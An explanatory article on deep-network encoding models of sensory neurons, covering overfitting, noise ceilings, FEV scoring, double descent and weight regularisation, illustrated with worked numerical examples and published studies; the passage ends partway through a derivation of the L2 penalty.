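# Overfitting and regularisation bias in deep networks fitted to sensory neurons

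## What is fitted, and to what data

A neuron in the visual or auditory system fires spikes, brief electrical pulses, at a rate that changes with what the animal sees or hears. Sensory neuroscientists have long aimed to build models that take any image or sound and predict a particular neuron's firing rate. They call these encoding models. Since about 2016 they have built many of them from deep networks, by showing an animal thousands of stimuli, recording the responses, and training a network until its outputs match the recording. Because the fitted network can process any stimulus with almost no computation, researchers often use it as a stand-in for the neurons, a "digital twin", and run in silico experiments on it with images they never had time to show the animal.

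These experiments depend on an accurate fit, which is difficult to achieve. The networks have tens of thousands to millions of adjustable parameters, a recording session lasts a few hours at most, and the same neuron responds differently to the same image each time it is shown.

### From stimulus to predicted rate

Most fitted networks have two parts. The core, which all the recorded neurons share, turns the stimulus into a large set of features. Each neuron has its own readout, which combines those features into one number, the predicted firing rate. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) describes a network fitted to the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical stage of vision) of two macaques. This network is small enough to follow step by step.

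The input is a grey image of 40 × 40 pixels. The first layer slides 32 filters, each 13 × 13 pixels, across the image and computes at every position how well the image matches the filter. This gives 32 feature maps. A fixed curve then bends the values, and two further layers repeat the operation on the maps with 3 × 3 filters. Out come 32 maps of 28 × 28 positions, or 25,088 numbers per image. The readout multiplies these numbers by a neuron's weights, adds them up and passes the sum through an output curve:

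$$\hat r_n(x) = f\Big(\sum_{i,j,k} w^{(n)}_{ijk}\,\Phi_{ijk}(x) + b_n\Big)$$

Here $\Phi_{ijk}(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$ for image $x$, $w^{(n)}$ are the weights of neuron $n$, $b_n$ is a constant, and $f$ is a curve that stays above zero, as firing rates must. A free weight for every feature at every position would require 25,088 weights per neuron. Cadena and colleagues used 867 parameters per neuron by building the weights from one spatial map and one short list of feature weights, which is one of several ways to restrict a readout. The core added 23,936 parameters, so the model for 166 neurons had 167,858 in all. They also tried a core from VGG-19, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and that model needed 25,601 readout weights per neuron and more than four million in total. The recording used 7,250 images.

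This layout has remained in use as the networks have changed. *V1T* (2023) replaces the convolutional core with a vision transformer, a newer type of image-recognition network, and keeps the neuron-specific readout. Work on mouse V1 has since moved to larger multimodal networks trained on images and video, as *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) describes. For macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) still pairs a shared convolutional core with a readout for each neuron.

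### Why one filter was not enough

The classical encoding model is the linear-nonlinear model: one linear filter on the stimulus, followed by a fixed curve that gives the firing rate. It fails for complex cells in V1, which fire to an edge of their preferred orientation whichever side of the edge is bright. Reversing an image's contrast flips the sign of any linear filter's output, so with the usual rising curve, a filter that predicts strong firing to one edge predicts weak firing to the reversed one. Energy models, from 1985, dealt with this by summing the squared outputs of paired filters, and later cascades added further filters. But every filter added parameters, and Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, pointed out that the amount of data one can collect from each neuron limits how expressive its model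 can be. Researchers had tried neural networks since around 1990, mostly fitting one neuron at a time. That changed when they trained one network on many neurons together. Antolík and colleagues did so for mouse V1 in 2016, McIntosh and colleagues used a convolutional network for the retina at about the same time, and by 2017 Klindt and colleagues and Kindel (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, had convolutional networks for V1.

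The improvement over the linear-nonlinear model was large in vision. On Cadena and colleagues' recordings, that model explained 16.3% of the stimulus-driven variance and the convolutional network explained 49.8%. For mouse V1, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues, 2025) reports corresponding figures of 31% and 73%. The linear-nonlinear model is a weak baseline, however. A hand-built bank of oriented filters with energy terms reached 45.6% on Cadena and colleagues' data, about four points below the network. The improvement was smaller in hearing. In *Network Receptive Field Modeling Reveals Extensive Integration and Multi-feature Selectivity*, Harper, Schoppe and colleagues (2016) fitted a small network to each of 76 neurons in ferret auditory cortex. This raised the average normalised correlation from 0.67 to 0.73, where 1 is the best score the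 noise allows. The stimuli were 20 sound clips of five seconds each.

### The recordings and what they cost

Most of these networks are fitted to either electrode recordings or calcium imaging. Electrodes detect spikes directly, with precise timing, from tens of neurons at a time. Calcium imaging films a fluorescent protein through a microscope as it brightens in active cells. It records thousands of neurons at once, but the signal is slow and indirect, and software has to estimate the underlying activity from it.

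A representative dataset comes from SENSORIUM, a public competition to predict activity in mouse V1. Willeke, Fahey and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensorium competition on predicting large-scale mouse primary visual cortex activity*, showed awake mice 5,000 natural images once each, mixed with a small set of test images shown ten times each. Each image stayed on the screen for half a second, after a blank screen of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A session of 6,000 to 7,000 presentations therefore lasted roughly 80 minutes to two hours. Other datasets differ in size but also combine many images shown once with a small, repeated test set.

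| Recording | Signal | Neurons | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antolík's mouse V1, first scan, in Klindt and colleagues | calcium imaging | 103 | 1,800, once each | 50, ten times each |
| Cadena and colleagues, macaque V1 | electrodes | 166 | 5,800, two or four times each | 1,450, two or four times each |
| Willeke and colleagues, mouse V1 (one animal) | calcium imaging | 7,776 | 5,000, once each | 200, ten times each |
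| Du and colleagues, mouse V1 (six animals) | calcium imaging | 29,608 | about 27,500 to 47,900 per animal | 500, up to ten times each |

Stimuli are repeated because a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* describes the response on the $n$th showing of a stimulus as a reliable part plus a part that changes from trial to trial, $r^{(n)}(t) = \mu(t) + \eta^{(n)}(t)$, and notes that the second part is considerable even in anaesthetised animals. In awake animals it includes the effects of running and arousal, which a model that receives only the image has to treat as noise. In Cadena and colleagues' data, the stimulus accounted for 28.5% of the variance of an average neuron's spike counts. The averages in *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* are 31% for V1 and 32% for V4.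 All three figures exclude the noisiest neurons. The proportions are low partly because the counts are small. An average rate of 21 spikes per second in a 60-millisecond window gives about 1.3 spikes per image.

Recording time is therefore the scarce resource. Experimenters can use it to show new images, which give the network more information about what drives the neuron, or to repeat images, which lets them measure how noisy the neuron is. In the SENSORIUM test animals, 2,000 of about 7,000 presentations were of repeated images. *High-contrast "gaudy" images improve the training of deep neural network models* (2020) estimates that training a network of tens of millions of parameters from scratch takes hundreds of thousands of images, far more than a session allows. Du and colleagues flashed 7.5 images per second for two to three hours, and they attribute much of their network's accuracy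 to the resulting 30,000 or so images per animal. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, pooled 323 sessions from 73 mice and more than 2.3 million neurons. Accuracy kept rising with more data, while the gains from a larger network levelled off.

### The Poisson loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recording, and the usual choice for spikes comes from a simple model of chance. Suppose the network predicts $r$ spikes on average in the counting window. If spikes occur independently of one another at a given rate, the count $y$ on any one trial follows a Poisson distribution:

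$$P(y \mid r) = \frac{r^{y} e^{-r}}{y!}$$

Better predictions make the recorded counts more probable. Taking the negative logarithm, summing over trials and dropping $\log y!$, which does not depend on the network, leaves the Poisson loss:

$$L = \sum_i \big[\, r(x_i) - y_i \log r(x_i) \,\big]$$

The slope of one term with respect to the prediction $r$ is $(r-y)/r$, where $y$ is the observed count. It is zero when prediction and count agree, and over several showings of one image the loss is lowest when $r$ equals the mean count. Dividing by $r$ suits the loss to spikes. If the prediction is two spikes short, the slope has size 2 when the prediction is 1 and the count is 3, but only 0.2 when the prediction is 10 and the count is 12. Squared error would give both misses the same slope. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so two extra spikes are unusual when one spike is expected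 and routine when ten are. Klindt and colleagues switched from squared error to the Poisson loss for real recordings because responses are never negative and their noise grows with their mean.

Researchers commonly use the same loss for calcium signals as for spike counts. Du and colleagues did, as did *Factorized Neural Processes for Neural Processes* (2020), with 4,335 neurons and 5,000 images. Because calcium signals are not counts, the loss no longer gives the exact probability of the data, but it still treats stronger responses as noisier. Harper and colleagues used squared error for their auditory neurons.

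### Training, validation and test data

When an image is shown only once, its $y_i$ combines the neuron's response to the image with chance variation on that trial, and the loss does not separate the two. A model overfits when it fits such chance variation in the training sample and so predicts new data less well. Regularisation is anything in the training objective, architecture or procedure that favours some solutions over others in order to reduce overfitting. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning method to one solution among all those that fit the data, and every regulariser contributes to it.

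A network's score on its own training data cannot reveal overfitting, so researchers divide the recording by stimulus. Cadena and colleagues set aside 20% of their images for testing and 20% of the remainder for validation, leaving 4,640 for training, 1,160 for validation and 1,450 for testing. Researchers fit the weights to the training images and use the validation images for choices that cannot be based on the training loss, mainly how strongly to regularise. For the version with the VGG-19 core, Cadena and colleagues tried four values for each of three penalty strengths, 64 combinations in all, separately for every neuron. Validation data also determine when to stop training early, once the validation score stops improving. *Factorized Neural Processes for Neural Processes* allows five checks without improvement. Because researchers pick whatever did best on the validation images, the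 validation score slightly overestimates the model's performance, so they must not use the test images for any of these choices.

A test set becomes less reliable when models are repeatedly tested on it. The SENSORIUM organisers kept two test sets of 100 images. They used the live set to score submissions for a public leaderboard over four months, and scored the final set only after the competition closed. *Retrospective on the SENSORIUM 2022 competition* (Willeke, Fahey and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three leading entries explained less of the stimulus-driven variance in the final set than in the live one (0.559 against 0.576 for the winner), while the organisers' two baseline models did slightly better on the final set. The differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the entrants had tuned their models slightly to the live images.

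### Scoring predictions of a noisy neuron

The simplest score is the correlation to average, which is the correlation across test images between the model's predictions and the neuron's responses averaged over repeats. Noise in these averages lowers the score even when the model is perfect. For example, if a neuron's true mean responses to four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes and a model predicts exactly those numbers, the score will usually still be below 1 because the measured averages differ from the true means.

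| Image | True mean, and prediction | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The perfect model has a correlation of 0.79 with the first trial, 0.95 with the second and 0.99 with their average. The best score that a perfect model can expect is the noise ceiling. For long recordings, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it as

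$$NC = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2/n}}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance that the stimulus causes, $\sigma_\eta^2$ the trial-to-trial variance and $n$ the number of repeats. If the stimulus causes 30% of the variance, as in the macaque recordings, the ceiling is 0.55 for single trials, 0.79 for averages of four and 0.90 for averages of ten. A raw correlation of 0.5 could thus be nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the repeats behind it. Kindel reported results relative to the ceiling for this reason, and found that 15% of the V1 neurons were within 10% of their limit.

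Raw correlations also determine which neurons are analysed. *Letting the neural code speak* keeps only neurons with a correlation to average above 0.4, which leaves 84% of the V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons. A neuron can fail that threshold either because the network models it badly or because the neuron is noisy.

The alternative is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Cadena and colleagues take the variance of the responses $y$ across repeats of one image and average it over images, which gives $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$. Explainable variance is what remains of the total:

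$$\text{explainable variance} = \mathrm{Var}[y] - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The fraction of explainable variance explained, FEV, then compares the model's error with this quantity after removing the noise from both:

$$\mathrm{FEV} = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum (y-\hat y)^2 - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\mathrm{Var}[y] - \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

The sum runs over all $N$ test trials, and $\hat y$ is the prediction. A perfect model has an FEV of 1, a model that always predicts the neuron's mean has an FEV of 0, and a model worse than that has a negative FEV. Unlike correlation, FEV also depends on the scale of the predictions, so a model that predicts twice the true rate has a lower FEV but the same correlation.

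FEV's weakness is the noise estimate. In the four-image example, the two trials give a noise variance of 3.25 and a total variance of 7.25, while the perfect model's mean squared error is 1.75. Two trials per image gave too high a noise estimate, so the formula returns an impossible FEV of 1.375. Real test sets are larger, but Klindt and colleagues had 50 test images with about ten repeats each and still reported correlations, partly because they considered FEV unreliable with so few repeats. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) distinguishes the bias of such estimates from their spread. In its simulations with 362 stimuli and four repeats, FEV was among the less biased published measures, whereas the uncorrected squared correlation of a perfect model averaged 0.67 at a moderate noise level. The spread was a greater problem.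 For many real neurons, the confidence interval around even the paper's own corrected estimate ran from 0 to 1, and in some recordings up to about 40% of the neurons were too noisy to evaluate any model usefully.

Studies usually exclude such neurons. Cadena and colleagues, the SENSORIUM organisers and Du and colleagues all compute FEV only for neurons in which the stimulus causes at least 15% of the response variance. This kept 166 of 262, 4,319 of 7,776 and 14,504 of 29,608 neurons respectively, so the published averages cover only the more reliable half or so of each recording.

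The noise ceiling is itself estimated with error. Maier and colleagues show that the common method based on variance across trials underestimates the ceiling when the strength of a neuron's response to the same stimulus drifts with the animal's state, because the method counts the drift as noise. Dividing a model's score by a ceiling that is too low makes the model look better than it is. With weak signals and short recordings, the same method tends to overestimate the ceiling, because it sets negative estimates to zero but keeps those that are too high by chance.

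Names and formulas also vary between papers. Du and colleagues write "FEV" for the share of a neuron's variance that is explainable, and "FEVE" for what Cadena and colleagues call FEV. For retinal neurons, *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* splits the repeats into two halves and uses the mean squared difference between the half-averages as the noise. That difference contains the noise of both halves, but the paper measures the model's error against only one half, so the formula as printed subtracts about twice the noise it should. This raises the FEV of any model that predicts better than the mean, though the effect is negligible with many repeats.

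## How a large network fits noise in a short recording

Suppose a neuron averages 1.3 spikes to an image but fires four on the only trial that shows it. Any weight change that raises the prediction for that image towards four then lowers the loss on that trial, whether the extra spikes came from the image or from chance. In a network with many weights, some change can usually raise this prediction while hardly altering the others. Such a change lowers the training error but tends to worsen predictions for new images. For a linear model, a short calculation gives the increase in error on new images from the number of weights, the number of training images and the strength of the noise.

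### A filter with 900 weights

One example is a neuron whose response is the output of a 30 × 30 filter applied to the image, plus noise. The filter has 900 weights, and the animal sees 1,800 images once each. With the stimulus-driven variance set to 1, the noise variance is 4 and the total is 5. The stimulus therefore accounts for 20% of the response variance, somewhat less than the 28.5% for Cadena and colleagues' average neuron.

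Treat the inputs as orthonormal for now, which means that every pixel has unit variance across the 1,800 images and no two pixels correlate. Least squares, the fit that minimises squared error on the training data, then estimates each weight separately by averaging the product of pixel and response:

$$\hat w_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} x_{ij}\,y_i = w_j + \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} x_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i$$

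Here $P$ is the number of images, $x_{ij}$ is pixel $j$ of image $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise on that trial. The last term is the chance correlation between the pixel and the noise. Its variance is 4/1,800, or about 0.0022. The true weights have an average square of only 1/900, or 0.0011, because their squares add up to the signal variance of 1. Chance therefore contributes twice as much variance to the fitted weights as the neuron does. The errors of all $N = 900$ weights add up when the filter meets a new image:

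$$E = \frac{N\sigma^2}{P} = \frac{900 \times 4}{1800} = 2$$

The expected error is twice the signal variance, so FEV is 1 − 2 = −1, and the fitted filter predicts worse than the neuron's mean response would. On the training data, however, the filter leaves an error of 2 out of a total variance of 5, so it appears to explain 60% of the variance, when a perfect model would explain 20%.

All of this error is estimation variance, which arises because each finite, noisy sample yields a different fit. If the experimenter repeated the session with 1,800 new images, the predictions of the two fitted filters would correlate at only about 0.33.

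The simplest remedy is to multiply every weight by the same factor $c$ below 1. The noise part of the error shrinks to $2c^2$, but the filter becomes too weak, which adds an error of $(1-c)^2$. The sum is smallest at $c = 1/3$, where it equals 2/3, and FEV rises from −1 to 1/3. Of the remaining error, 0.22 is estimation variance and 0.44 is regularisation bias, the systematic error from pulling the solution away from the neuron's true function. Uniform shrinkage corrects only the scale of the predictions, so their correlation with the neuron's true mean response stays at 0.58 and the filter looks just as ragged.

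### Chance correlations among the images

Real image sets are never orthonormal. Even if every pixel were independent Gaussian noise, a sample of 1,800 images would by accident contain some patterns of pixels that vary a lot and others that hardly vary. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out what this does to a linear model with many weights. The noise in the fitted weights along any one pattern is proportional to $\sigma^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ measures how much the pattern varies in the sample. Least squares has to divide by $\lambda$ to recover the weight, and where $\lambda$ is small the division blows up the noise. With two images per weight, the best-sampled pattern varies about 34 times as much as the worst-sampled one. The expected error becomes

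$$E = \frac{\sigma^2}{P/N - 1} = \frac{4}{2-1} = 4$$

and FEV drops from −1 to −3. The best L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, shrinks the badly sampled patterns more than the others and brings FEV back to 0.30. That is close to the 1/3 of the orthonormal case, so accidental correlations are ruinous without regularisation and cheap with it.

They also affect the choice between new and repeated images. If the experimenter used the 1,800 presentations to show 900 images twice each, averaging would halve the noise, and the orthonormal formula would again give an error of 2. But there would be only one image per weight, some patterns would barely vary, and the error of least squares would grow without limit in a large model.

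Natural images add further correlations because neighbouring pixels are similar. Most of the variance lies in coarse patterns of light and dark, so the recording constrains a neuron's weights for fine detail only weakly. Correlated inputs of any kind leave some weights poorly constrained. In *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion*, Joukes, Yu and colleagues (2017) fitted cortical neurons with weighted sums of network units, many of which responded alike. They warned that ordinary least squares typically gives pairs of similar units large weights of opposite sign, and used ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty.

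### The widening gap during training

Researchers train fitted networks step by step by gradient descent, so the fit to noise develops over time. For a linear model that starts from zero weights, Advani and colleagues derive the expected error along a pattern of sample variance $\lambda$ after training time $t$:

$$\sigma_w^2\, e^{-2\lambda t/\tau} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t/\tau}\right)^2$$

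Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the true weights and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The first term is the part of the filter still to be learned, which shrinks during training, and the second is the noise learned so far, which grows. Badly sampled patterns are the slowest to learn and end up with the most noise, so stopping early helps. In the orthonormal example all weights grow at the same rate, and the errors are as follows.

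| Share of the least-squares filter learned | Error on training trials | Error on new trials | FEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 2.33 | 5.00 | 0 |
| all | 2.00 | 6.00 | −1 |

The training error falls throughout. The error on new trials falls slightly at first, returns to its starting value when the filter is two-thirds learned, and then keeps rising. Two-thirds of the fall in training error comes from fitting noise. Stopping when the filter is one-third learned gives exactly the same FEV as the best shrinkage, because here the two procedures produce the same filter. When the patterns differ in variance, the match is only approximate, but in a test with less noise Advani and colleagues found that early stopping came within 3% of the best L2 penalty, provided the initial weights were small.

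Depth and nonlinearity do not greatly change this picture. The same study found that depth changes how fast deep linear networks learn but leaves the pattern in place. For nonlinear networks, it relied on simulation. A random network with 30 hidden units generated 300 noisy responses, with signal and noise equally strong. Networks of 1 to 16,326 hidden units were then trained on these responses, adjusting only the output weights. The largest network predicted best when training stopped at the best moment, but after very long training the best network had about 60 hidden units. The difference was larger when all the weights were trained, with the best network having 34,430 hidden units with early stopping and about five without it.

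### Why counting parameters misleads

In a fitted network, not every weight is free, and a response can inform the weights of more than one neuron. The arithmetic for the 900-weight filter assumes otherwise, so it can't rule out fitting a network such as Cadena and colleagues', which has 167,858 parameters and was trained on 4,640 images.

Suppose ten neurons share the filter of the example, each at its own known position in the image. Each image then supplies responses to ten different patches, so 18,000 responses constrain the same 900 weights. The expected error of plain least squares falls from 2 to 900 × 4/18,000 = 0.2, and FEV rises from −1 to 0.80. The best shrinkage raises it only to 0.83. A convolutional core relies on this effect, since it applies each filter at every position and all neurons use its output. The benefit depends on the neurons actually sharing a filter. If their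 filters differ, the model fits an average filter to all of them, and more data would not correct this.

Some of a model's weights may also not be free to fit noise. Effective capacity is the range of functions that a model can in practice reach with a given training procedure and dataset. In the shrunken filter, each weight moves only a third of the way towards the value that best fits the data, so the 900 weights count as about 300 for fitting noise. Gradient descent adds another limit when a linear model has more weights than images. Patterns that never occur in the sample produce no learning, so the weights along them keep their initial values. Advani and colleagues call these directions in weight space the frozen subspace. If the initial weights are small, these unchanged weights do not harm prediction, however many there are.

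Counting data points can also mislead. Joukes and colleagues defended a network of more than 20,000 weights for neurons in V2, the area after V1, by noting that over four million data points constrained it. That figure is 123 neurons times five time bins times 7,168 checkerboard patterns. But each pattern stayed the same through its five bins, so the network received only 7,168 different inputs. Their stronger argument was that they measured performance on patterns not used in training.

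### Double descent

Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because a model with too few parameters misses the signal and one with too many fits the noise. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues drew attention to cases where the error falls again as the model grows further, and named this double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training response exactly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces earlier reports back about three decades and shows the effect in both a linear model and a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network.

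The 900-weight filter shows how it arises. With Gaussian inputs and the same noise, Advani and colleagues' formulas give the expected FEV for recordings of different lengths:

| Images, once each | Images per weight | FEV without regularisation | FEV with the best L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| 450 | 0.5 | −3.5 | 0.09 |
| 900 | 1 | no lower limit | 0.17 |
| 1,800 | 2 | −3 | 0.30 |
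| 4,500 | 5 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 9,000 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

At 900 images the model can barely fit every response, and only by giving huge weights to patterns that hardly vary. With fewer images many exact fits exist, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The unregularised model therefore predicts better from 90 images than from 1,800, because it learns very little from the 90, but its FEV is still below zero. With a well-chosen penalty the peak in error at 900 images disappears and more data always helps. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the same point about deep networks, where the effect is not expected with early stopping or similar regularisation and is generally absent when researchers scale up language models and vision transformers.

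Whether the second descent ends lower than the first depends on the noise. Advani and colleagues trained networks for a very long time at two noise levels. When the signal variance was ten times the noise variance, the largest networks predicted best and early stopping hardly mattered. When it was one-hundredth of the noise variance, smaller networks did better. The average macaque neurons of the previous section have signal-to-noise variance ratios of about 0.4 to 0.45, and even at a ratio of 1 the best long-trained network in the simulations was a small one. For cortical recordings, then, theory gives little reason to expect that increasing network size alone will prevent overfitting.

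There is little direct evidence from neurons. Advani and colleagues used simulations and handwritten digits. *Exploring an EM-algorithm for banded regression in computational neuroscience* mentions that encoding models with far more predictors than observations may predict well with almost no explicit penalty, but it takes this from general theory. *Structural Eigenmodes of the Brain to Improve the Source Localization of EEG* did find the characteristic shape in brain signals. Its method for locating the sources of scalp recordings performed worst when the model had about as many brain patterns as there were sensors, and improved steadily as the number of patterns rose beyond that. But locating sources is a different problem from predicting a neuron's response to an image, and nobody appears to have traced the full curve for a network fitted to sensory neurons.

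Existing sweeps of network size and data show nothing unusual. OmniMouse's gains levelled off as its networks grew. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), prediction of visual-cortex responses improved steadily with the number of training samples, with no dip and no clear plateau. Regularised training would produce such curves whether or not test error would peak without regularisation.

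### The retina study of McIntosh and colleagues

McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2016) made the best-known claim that a large network can overfit less than a small model, in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*. They used electrode arrays to record from 37 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, in three salamander retinas. They showed the retinas white noise (a flickering checkerboard of random black and white squares) and natural scenes (photographs that changed every second and jittered in between to imitate small eye movements).

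The network received the last 400 milliseconds of the stimulus. It had two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 filters, and a final layer that gave each cell its own weights. The authors fitted its roughly 150,000 weights jointly to all the cells of a retina with the Poisson loss. They drew 10% of the data at random for validation, stopped training early, and compared many architectures before choosing this one. The competing models were the linear-nonlinear model and the generalised linear model (GLM), which adds feedback from the cell's own recent spikes. A linear-nonlinear filter covering the whole stimulus needs 100,000 weights per cell, so they cropped the stimulus around each cell's receptive field, which left 4,843 weights, and added an L2 penalty.

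For both kinds of stimulus, the network predicted the cells' responses much better than either competitor, and its accuracy came close to the reliability of the cells. A network trained on 25 minutes of data also predicted held-out responses better than a linear-nonlinear model fitted to the full 60 minutes. The group concluded that linear-nonlinear models were "more susceptible to overfitting than CNNs, despite having fewer parameters" (CNNs are convolutional networks). The advantage was larger on the group's earlier poster, *Convolutional Neural Network Models of the Retina* (2016), which gave the figures as 8 minutes against 60.

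The conclusion is easy to believe when the network is compared with the uncropped linear-nonlinear model. With about 12 cells per retina, the network has some 12,000 weights per cell, about an eighth of that model's 100,000. An hour of white noise at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, so the linear-nonlinear model has roughly one frame per weight, and a ratio near one is the worst case in the table above. The network's filters, by contrast, are fitted to data from every image position and every cell.

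The cropped model is a harder case because it has fewer weights per cell than the network and about 22 frames per weight. It could still be the noisier fit. Advani and colleagues show that whatever a model cannot represent acts on its weights much like extra noise. A ganglion cell combines light nonlinearly across its receptive field, and a single linear filter cannot represent the nonlinear part of the response. In the retina, where trial noise is low, this extra noise can be larger than the trial noise. A network that captures the nonlinear part has less unexplained response to fit by accident.

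But the 25-minute comparison cannot distinguish overfitting from underfitting. A model that is too simple predicts held-out data poorly however long the recording, even if it has fitted no noise. The sign of overfitting is a gap between training and validation scores. In the published reviews from NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the cropped model's training correlation rose with more data. An overfitted model's training correlation should fall, because noise is harder to fit in a longer recording. A penalty of fixed strength could produce the rise, because it affects the fit more when the recording is short, but the problem would then be too much regularisation. Other reviewers doubted that the competing models were at their best. The GLM lacked the connections between cells that had made it accurate in earlier work, and the paper did not test models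 with several filters per cell. The study therefore supports the claim that a large shared network can predict well from little data, but it does not establish that the cropped linear-nonlinear model failed because it overfitted.

McIntosh and colleagues found that networks trained on white noise predicted responses to natural scenes better than linear-nonlinear models or GLMs trained on the same noise. In *Revealing Fine Structures of the Retinal Receptive Field by Deep Learning Networks* (2018), networks trained on white noise also predicted responses to 300 briefly flashed photographs quite well. Later results are less favourable. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues found that networks fitted to white noise missed several known retinal effects that networks fitted to natural scenes reproduced, including the burst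 of spikes when a flash is missing from a regular series. In *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina*, neither linear-nonlinear nor convolutional models trained on one kind of stimulus accurately predicted responses to the other.

Such failures may be partly due to estimation error that the training stimulus conceals. If natural movies contain little fine detail, errors in the weights for fine detail barely affect predictions for other movies, but they show up once white noise drives those weights strongly. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, found such an asymmetry in 172 marmoset ganglion cells. They fitted linear-nonlinear models to one stimulus, kept the spatial filters and refitted the remaining parameters to the other stimulus. Correlation fell by 0.08 to 0.20,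 depending on the cell type, when filters from movies were used on white noise, but by only 0.02 to 0.08 when filters from white noise were used on movies. The researchers considered whether movies constrain the filters too weakly, but doubted that this fully explains the asymmetry. Filters fitted to white noise lacked the inhibitory surround that ganglion cells are known to have, which suggests that the cells process the two stimuli differently.

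### Overfitting the validation set

Using the validation set to choose when to stop training, how strongly to regularise and which architecture to use can overfit that set too. Each validation score is the model's true score plus an error that depends on the particular images and trial noise in the set. Picking the highest score favours settings whose error raised their score, so the chosen score is too high on average and the chosen setting may not be the best one.

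Cadena and colleagues compared 64 penalty combinations per neuron on 1,160 validation images. A correlation measured on that many images has a standard error of about 0.03. If all 64 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would overstate that combination's true performance by about 2.35 standard errors, or 0.07. The real inflation is smaller because all the combinations are scored on the same images with the same noise, so their errors are largely correlated. The inflation grows with fewer validation images and with a wider search over models that differ more from one another. Choosing one setting for a whole population reduces it, since the errors of many neurons partly average out.

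Validation data can also fail to reveal overfitting if they are single time points drawn at random from a continuous recording. Neighbouring time points in a movie share most of their recent stimulus and often the same burst of spikes, so almost every validation point has near-copies in the training data, and a model that has memorised a burst scores well on both sets. Holding out whole stretches of the recording avoids most of this problem.

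When data are too scarce for a separate test set, nested cross-validation holds out each part of the data in turn. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026) applied it to fMRI, which measures brain activity through blood flow, with 720 stimuli divided into eight parts. For each held-out part, the study used five-fold cross-validation within the other seven to choose the penalty from 29 values, refitted the model and then predicted the held-out responses. A model that always predicted the training mean had a correlation of −0.092 instead of 0, because holding out stimuli with strong responses lowers the mean of the rest.

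Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, instead trained a separate convolutional network for each of 2,465 neurons in mouse V1, on 200 to 2,200 images. They chose the hyperparameters using ten of the neurons and reported scores for the other 2,455. For those, the networks predicted responses better than linear regression with either of two standard penalties, even though the neurons shared no filters.

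## Penalties on the weights and the assumptions they encode

In the orthonormal example, multiplying all 900 weights by one third raised FEV from −1 to 1/3. Researchers get the same effect during training by adding a penalty, a term that makes some weight settings costlier than others:

$$\text{objective} = L(w) + \alpha\,R(w)$$

$L$ is the squared error or the Poisson loss, $R$ is the penalty and $\alpha$ is its strength. The common penalties for fitted networks are L2, L1, smoothness and group sparsity. Each encodes an assumption about the neuron, and that assumption determines the weights that the recording does not constrain.

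### Where the formulas come from

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data is proportional to the probability of the data given those weights times the prior probability of the weights. The most probable weights therefore minimise

$$-\log p(\text{data}\mid w) - \log p(w)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* describes every regulariser of this form as a prior belief about which weights are plausible.

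Suppose the weights come independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2$. Then $-\log p(w)$ is the sum of $w_j^2/2\sigma_w^2$ plus a constant. With Gaussian response noise of variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying everything by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_w^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

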